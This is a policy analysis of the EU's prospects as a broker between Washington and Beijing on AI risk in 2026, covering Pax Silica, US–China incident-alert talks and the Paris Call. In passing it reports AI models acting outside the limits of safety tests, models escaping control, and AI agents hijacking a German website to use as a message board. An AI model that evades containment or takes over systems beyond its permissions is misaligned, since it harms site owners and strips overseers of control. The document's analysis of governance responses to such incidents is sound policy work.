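Under an exclusivity demand, Washington would penalise the EU for its relationship with China. A broker is useful only because it can deal with both sides, so Brussels could not protect its role by complying. It can pay a tariff and remain a broker, but if it promised Washington to stay out of Chinese-led work on AI, it would give up part of that role.

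Read literally, the draft is less demanding than that. Its objection is to joining China's framework, which a broker does not have to do. Algeria carried messages between Washington and Tehran without being allied with either. Brussels could stay out of the Chinese organisation, which it apparently had no plans to join, and keep talking to Chinese officials about AI risk.

The Commission would have to guess which dealings with China Washington would accept. The EU could attend the Chinese organisation as an observer, help draft a safety standard there or agree a joint text with Beijing on how to report AI incidents, all without becoming a member. But an official who thinks that a trusted partner cannot support a "competing vision" might object to all of these. Since Washington controls the supply of chips and advanced models, the Commission would probably be cautious. If China chose to conduct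 its diplomacy on AI safety mainly through its own organisation, that caution would keep the EU out of the talks where a broker is most needed.

Beijing also has to believe that the EU can broker independently of Washington. On 25 June, the day the Commission confirmed that the EU had joined, the state-run Global Times published *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). In it, Ding Chun of Fudan University warned that Europe might face American constraints on chips and AI equipment that reach beyond US borders, and doubted that Washington treats its allies as equal partners. Ding does not speak for the Chinese government, but an official in Beijing could easily conclude that Washington had approved Brussels' proposals in advance.

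A country can have close ties to Washington and still act as a broker. Qatar, which hosts a major American air base and belongs to Pax Silica, hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban. It could host them because Washington wanted the channel open. The draft letter suggests that Washington does not want its partners to keep such channels on AI, even though Washington itself talks to Beijing about AI.

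### The San Francisco declaration

In November 2026 the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, which it wanted partners to endorse in San Francisco on 15 November. Three days before the meeting, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments were concerned about vague definitions, a "terminology clash over superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy.

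The August draft makes the worry about definitions easy to understand. If a pact requires members to protect "sensitive" technology or avoid untrusted suppliers without defining either term, the government that runs the group can decide later what they mean. It would matter a great deal to a broker whether a joint research project with a Chinese university counted as a breach.

The clash over superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, is the closest Pax Silica has come to the subject of AI risk. It is unclear whether the two sides disagreed about the danger or only about the word. Even a disagreement about the word would show that they lack a shared vocabulary for the most extreme risks, which a broker would need before drafting terms for Washington and Beijing.

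The governments were defending an assurance on regulatory autonomy that the Commission had given them in June. That assurance covered a declaration on supply chains. A broader pact on economic security could also cover export controls and investment screening, which the Commission had expressly excluded.

Ten countries, including the United States, India and Israel, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* gives the full name as the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according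 to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

Reports count ten countries as signatories, but Pax Silica had 24 member countries in June, so most of them did not sign at first. The EU was probably among those that did not, since the reports count only countries and Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) describes the signatories as founding members, which the EU was not. This evidence is imperfect because India was not a founding member either. Some individual EU governments may have signed.

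If the EU did stay out, slow internal approval may have been a reason alongside its objections. The Commission had needed more than two months to get a mandate for a much vaguer text, and governments were still raising concerns three days before the meeting. Brussels may yet join, and it would not miss much money by waiting, since Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported in December that it was still unclear how Washington would finance a proposed $250 million fund and the $50 million project in Panama.

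### The four tests

Pax Silica is the best evidence that Washington still thinks Brussels is worth talking to. The State Department answered the Commission's questions about how the group would work, gave it assurances to pass on to sceptical governments and was keen to have its signature by mid-May. The department wanted Europe's market and ASML's machines, and neither European digital law nor the row over X deterred it. But the Commission was dealing with the State Department's economic office. In the same month, the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's European users, apparently without considering the partnership, so good relations with Helberg do not give Brussels access to every American decision on AI.

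AI risk was barely on the agenda. At the June summit Helberg said that Washington viewed danger "in a practical way", in terms of cyber security and threats to critical infrastructure. That leaves some common ground with the AI Act's rules on cyberattacks. But the texts are about building and selling AI, and the argument over superintelligence seems to have been about the wording of a communiqué.

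Brussels fares worst on its freedom to deal with China. The August draft is the first American document since February 2025 to make partnership on AI depend on keeping away from a Chinese initiative. There is no evidence that Washington sent the draft, so Brussels has not formally lost any freedom. But Brussels and Beijing now know what at least part of the State Department wants.

On reliability, the Commission joined without giving up any of its digital laws, and it started enforcing the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models six weeks later. European governments also objected to the wider pact instead of accepting whatever Washington proposed. Beijing could find that somewhat reassuring, but it would also notice that the EU joined a group aimed at China largely because it feared losing access to American chips.

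## The US–China AI talks and the Paris Call in autumn 2026

In September 2026, a month after the State Department drafted its letter warning partners against China's AI organisation, the United States opened its own talks with China on AI risk. Europe had no visible part in them. In November, President Macron gathered governments and AI companies in Paris to sign a declaration on the same subject, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

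### What Washington asked of Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. In early September, people briefed on the plans told Reuters that these would be the first official US–China talks exclusively about AI since Trump returned to office (The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*). Biden administration officials had met a Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the two sides announced no agreement.

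Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It also suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to help prevent such attacks. One of Reuters' sources said Washington was worried about a future Chinese model with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

The break-ins that summer had made the subject urgent, and they were a problem for China as well as the United States. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that had acted outside the intended limits of safety tests.

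A weakness of the self-policing proposal was that American laboratories would have shared security information with companies their own government accused of theft. Washington also planned to complain about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a more expensive one. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way. There is no public sign that the two governments agreed to the proposal.

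Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Bessent said the "No. 1" and "No. 2" AI powers needed to be more open with each other. The two sides kept chip export controls out of these talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's state news agency reported the meeting under the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* but gave no details of what the two sides had said about AI (Xinhua, 2026).

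Jamieson Greer, who handles the tariff dispute with the EU, joined Bessent in describing the results to reporters. The US and China had also agreed to start work on a new "Board of Trade". American trade officials thus took part in a round of talks with Beijing that covered both trade and AI risk, whereas in the tariff talks between Washington and Brussels, neither side had reported discussing AI risk.

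### The Washington summit and Trump's public position

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. They agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This makes it more likely that the dispute over superintelligence in the Pax Silica negotiations that November was about a word the Americans had chosen. If the White House is right, Beijing had accepted a word that European governments were still objecting to two months later.

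In public, Trump sounded as if nothing had changed. He wrote that morning that super intelligence would be a big topic at the summit, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xi, standing next to him at the White House, said that AI should always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, takes this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match.

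Trump's rejection of global rules is more compatible with an AI alert channel than his tone suggests. He can reject such rules and still want Beijing to warn Washington if a Chinese model escapes control. An alert channel does not slow anyone's research, give power to an international body or require an American company to get permission for anything. This is discouraging for Brussels, because the most distinctive thing it could offer in such talks is its experience with binding rules, which Trump had made clear he did not want.

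Before the summit, *AI Safety – Little Hope for a US-China Deal* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collected predictions from fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. Kevin Allison predicted "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best, because Beijing understands "risk" above all as a danger to the Communist Party. The summit produced roughly his best case. Emily Otto was more hopeful about the problem of controlling AI, since neither government wants a system it cannot stop.

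### From Washington to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

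Testing before release and reporting serious incidents are also two of the main duties in the European code of practice, which the US Mission called excessively burdensome in 2025. The dialogue differs in an important way, since it involves two governments exchanging information rather than demands on companies. Even so, Washington can no longer be said to consider these subjects unfit for diplomacy.

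How the channel would work is much less clear. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The alert threshold matters most, because setting it too high would let each side keep an embarrassing escape to itself, while setting it too low would fill the channel with minor faults. Brussels has already worked on this problem in the code of practice, which sorts incidents by the harm they do and gives each kind a deadline.

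Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Chinese state media emphasised Xi's call to keep relations on course (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Ng (2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) reported that the meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. According to EconoTimes (2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*), Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

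The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers far more decisions but requires less human control, since a human can be "involved" in a strike by approving a target list drawn up by a machine.

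### Did Europe have any part in the talks?

The main meetings took place in New York, Washington and Shenzhen, and no European government hosted them. The published accounts name only American and Chinese negotiators and describe no mediator. It is unclear from these accounts whether Washington privately briefed Brussels or any other European capital.

The nearest thing to a European connection came on 9 November, the day before Bessent gave his speech on the China dialogue, when he took part in Macron's meeting on AI safety. Nobody has reported that he told the Europeans what he expected from Shenzhen or heard what they wanted him to raise there. The French president, rather than the European Commission, hosted the meeting.

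Europe was a more useful host in 2025, when Bessent and He held rounds of trade talks in Geneva, London, Stockholm and Madrid. Sweden and Spain apply all the EU laws that Washington attacks, but Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, still negotiated with China there. Hosting talks is far from brokering a deal, but these meetings suggest that Washington's hostility to European law does not rule out European capitals as venues.

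### Britain as a comparison

If EU law is what keeps Europe out of the talks, Britain should have a better chance of taking part. It left the EU in 2020, has no AI Act and, like the United States, declined to sign the 2025 Paris declaration.

Britain also has closer technical ties with Washington. Its AI Security Institute and the American institute agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The cooperation continued after the change of administration. In September 2025 both companies described how the two institutes had searched for weaknesses in their safeguards, and in June 2026 the British institute again helped to test Fable 5.

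In September 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, claimed for his country the broker's role that Brussels might want. He said Britain was "uniquely positioned" to lead on AI because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and that its expertise could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Burnham was due to meet Trump on 22 September, two days before Xi's visit to the White House. Downing Street expected AI to dominate his diplomatic meetings that week.

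There is no sign that Britain had any role in what Trump and Xi agreed. Burnham's own plan was for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. The institute is to draft standards for governments to discuss. No other government had yet agreed to the compact, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

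Britain's experience is evidence against the idea that EU law is the main obstacle, but the comparison is imperfect because the American complaint about European regulation extends to Britain too. Britain has its own Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful content on platforms, and a 2% digital services tax that falls mostly on American companies. In December 2025 Washington suspended a technology agreement it had signed with London three months earlier, which included joint work by the two countries' AI institutes. It reportedly did so out of frustration over the digital tax and food standards.

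Japan is a better test because it is a friendly country largely without these quarrels. It belongs to Pax Silica, took part in the G7's work on AI and has no equivalent of the DSA, yet it does not appear in accounts of the US–China talks either. Since countries with such different relations to Washington are all missing, a law that only some of them have is unlikely to be the reason.

Britain does have an advantage over Brussels in its institute's technical skill, which others want. In October the institute renewed a partnership with its Canadian counterpart to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The chancellor, John Healey, has also discussed Britain's G20 plans with Bessent, who leads the US talks with China. Burnham made his bid only in September, so Washington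 and Beijing could still decide they want outside help with testing, which Britain would be able to offer.

### Other reasons for Europe's absence

The simplest alternative explanation is that the United States and China don't need an intermediary because they can talk directly, unlike the United States and Iran when Algeria carried their messages. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and their deputies met in between.

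This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for every absence, including Britain's and Japan's. But it still leaves some work for a broker, because two governments can talk constantly without believing each other. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust is one of the main obstacles to the alert system. If Beijing tells Washington that an escaped model did no damage, American officials have to decide whether that is true. A third party with its own technical staff might help them check, if both governments were willing to give it access.

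Another reason is that Europe has few frontier AI developers. Bessent wants to hear from the "No. 2" AI power, and an alert system is most useful between the countries whose models are likely to cause the incidents. Mistral is a capable company, but US officials are not worried about one of its models escaping. The shortage of frontier developers explains why the EU is not a party to the talks, but it explains less well why the EU is not a broker, since Switzerland had no leading developer either when it hosted the talks of May 2024.

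AI incidents that start in other countries can still harm Europe. Reuters reported in September that agents built by OpenAI had hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026 and used it as a message board. The German government might not have learned of this through a US–China alert channel, so the EU has a strong interest in receiving such warnings itself, even if it never has many to send.

The third explanation is that nobody is sure who speaks for Europe. Macron led the discussion of American models at Evian and called the meeting in Paris, while the Commission enforces the AI Act and national governments decide foreign policy. An American official who wanted a European view on talks with China would have several offices to contact. But the difficulty is easy to exaggerate, because American officials know to contact the Commission when they want to discuss a fine on Google. Divided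 representation probably helps determine which Europeans get a hearing on AI risk, but it does not explain why no Europeans were at the talks.

US hostility to EU digital law is a smaller obstacle to European brokering than direct contact between Washington and Beijing, and probably a smaller one than the shortage of European AI developers. It may matter more later if Washington and Beijing decide they need a third party, because a US administration that regards the Commission as a censor would presumably prefer London, Geneva or Singapore. If the two governments choose one of those while Brussels is offering the same service, the case that hostility is the obstacle will be much stronger.

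### What the Paris Call promises

Macron held his meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people joined by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That evening, the French presidency published the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

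The signatories make three sets of promises, which the Dutch government published in full in its *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026):

- They will establish a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing tools and the results of stress tests.
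- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build in ways to shut a model down. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage.
- Governments, companies and researchers will share information about serious incidents and build rapid alert systems. Governments will also offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

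The Paris Call deals much more directly with AI risk than the declaration that 60 signatories endorsed in Paris in 2025. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It also mentions "abliteration", the removal of safeguards from a model whose weights anyone can download. Vance told the 2025 summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Twenty-one months later, two of America's leading developers signed the Paris Call, which is almost entirely about that subject.

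The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). It describes the text as still open to new endorsements.

The Dutch version, published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says that Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and described his plans for the G20, but it does not mention a signature. If Britain did sign, that supports the reason it gave for refusing in 2025, which was that that year's text avoided the harder questions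 about national security.

Neither list includes an EU institution. Only three of the EU's 27 member states appear on them, and Germany does not. France had the standing to convene the meeting but could not make commitments on behalf of the EU, whose AI Office is the European body with powers over these models.

### The criticism that it lacks force

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, Stanciuc reported. This is hard to dispute, because the text sets no deadlines, penalties or level of risk at which a developer must stop. On incident reporting, the signatories recognise "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The US and the EU planned a public repository of testing methods in 2022 too, and there is no sign that they finished it.

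Some of the firmest language is conditional. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are standards that each country's competent authorities establish or recognise. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the main national authority is the US government, which signed nothing and opposes binding rules.

The declaration also adds little to what many of the companies had already accepted in Europe. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Google signed the code but not the Paris Call, and xAI, which accepted the code's safety chapter, is not on either Paris list. Brussels therefore has more precise commitments than Macron obtained, and has them from more of the leading developers.

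The Paris Call goes further than European law in one useful respect. Developers promise to be able to shut down models "including during training and internal use", the stage at which the summer's break-ins began. The Commission says the AI Act covers that stage, but lawyers disagree. A voluntary promise does not settle the legal question, though it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue in court that Europe has no authority over a model in training after promising Macron that it could shut one down.

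### American companies without their government

Europe has a reasonable case for dealing with the AI companies directly, because they build the models, hold the logs and usually learn of an incident first. They were also more willing than their government to discuss rules. On 23 September Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg reported that Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways to verify commitments, and finally building a global alert system.

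Washington has not publicly tried to stop this. Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, which he probably would not have done if the administration saw it as a plot against American industry. European governments can use such meetings to agree on test methods and learn about incidents without waiting for the White House to change its mind about global governance.

The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 shows the limit of the approach. A company can sincerely promise to share a warning with Paris or Brussels and then be ordered not to. The more serious the incident, the more likely Washington is to treat the information as a matter of national security, so the promise is least reliable for the incidents Europe most needs to hear about.

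Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did China or any Chinese company, so a signatory that slows down to repair a dangerous model has no assurance that its competitors will do the same. Amodei told the Security Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. He was asking governments for an agreement, which a declaration among companies and a handful of mostly middle-sized countries does not provide.

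It helps even less with brokering. OpenAI cannot accept a Chinese proposal on behalf of the United States, and Macron had no Chinese signatory whose proposal he could carry. Convening the companies is a workable way to improve Europe's knowledge of American models, but it cannot replace talks between the governments, because the most important decisions belong to the United States and China, and both stayed out.

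### What EU leaders discussed in Dublin

Later that week, EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that humans may lose control of AI, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral. According to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026), they talked about how Europe can build its own AI industry while making sure the technology is developed responsibly.

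The guests reflect the EU's two main concerns fairly well. Hinton could explain the dangers of the most capable AI systems, and Mensch could make the case for Europe having such systems. Mensch's company, Mistral, had asked in 2025 for a pause in the AI Act, so the leaders also heard both sides of their own debate about regulation.

Heads of government helped Europe's credibility by discussing loss of control, which most leaders had left to side events in Paris in 2025. According to Euronews's summary, the Dublin discussion covered what Europe should build and how to make it safe, but not diplomacy with Washington or Beijing. Burnham had said that he wanted the role of broker, but for Europe to take it on, its governments would need to decide that they want it, what they would propose and who would present it.

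### The four tests

In autumn 2026 Bessent, the American official who mattered most on this subject, joined Macron's video meeting ten days before the Shenzhen talks. This gave France, rather than the EU, access to him, and about 50 people were on the call. The planned technology dialogue between the US and the EU would be a better channel if it brought the AI Office together with the people who prepare Bessent's talks.

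Washington was far more willing to discuss AI risk than at any time since February 2025. The administration now discusses incidents, testing before release and human control of military AI with its main rival. In 2025 it seemed unwilling to discuss AI risk with anyone, but that explanation no longer fits. This makes Brussels's position more uncomfortable, because Washington evidently thinks the subject is worth discussing and has chosen to discuss it with somebody else.

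The dialogue may give Brussels a little more freedom to deal with China. The State Department would find it awkward to punish the Commission for discussing incident reports with Chinese officials while the Treasury secretary is doing the same. But great powers often forbid their partners to do things they do themselves, and Washington was already preparing its own talks when the draft letter of August came. The Paris Call did not test whether Washington would tolerate European dealings with China, because China did not sign it.

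There is less evidence about Brussels's reliability, because it made no public proposal in either effort that anyone could pressure it to drop. But it kept asking OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their incidents during the same weeks that both companies were signing declarations with Macron. Chinese officials looking for a steady European partner would learn more from that persistence than from the signatures, though they would also notice that Brussels had not yet offered them anything.
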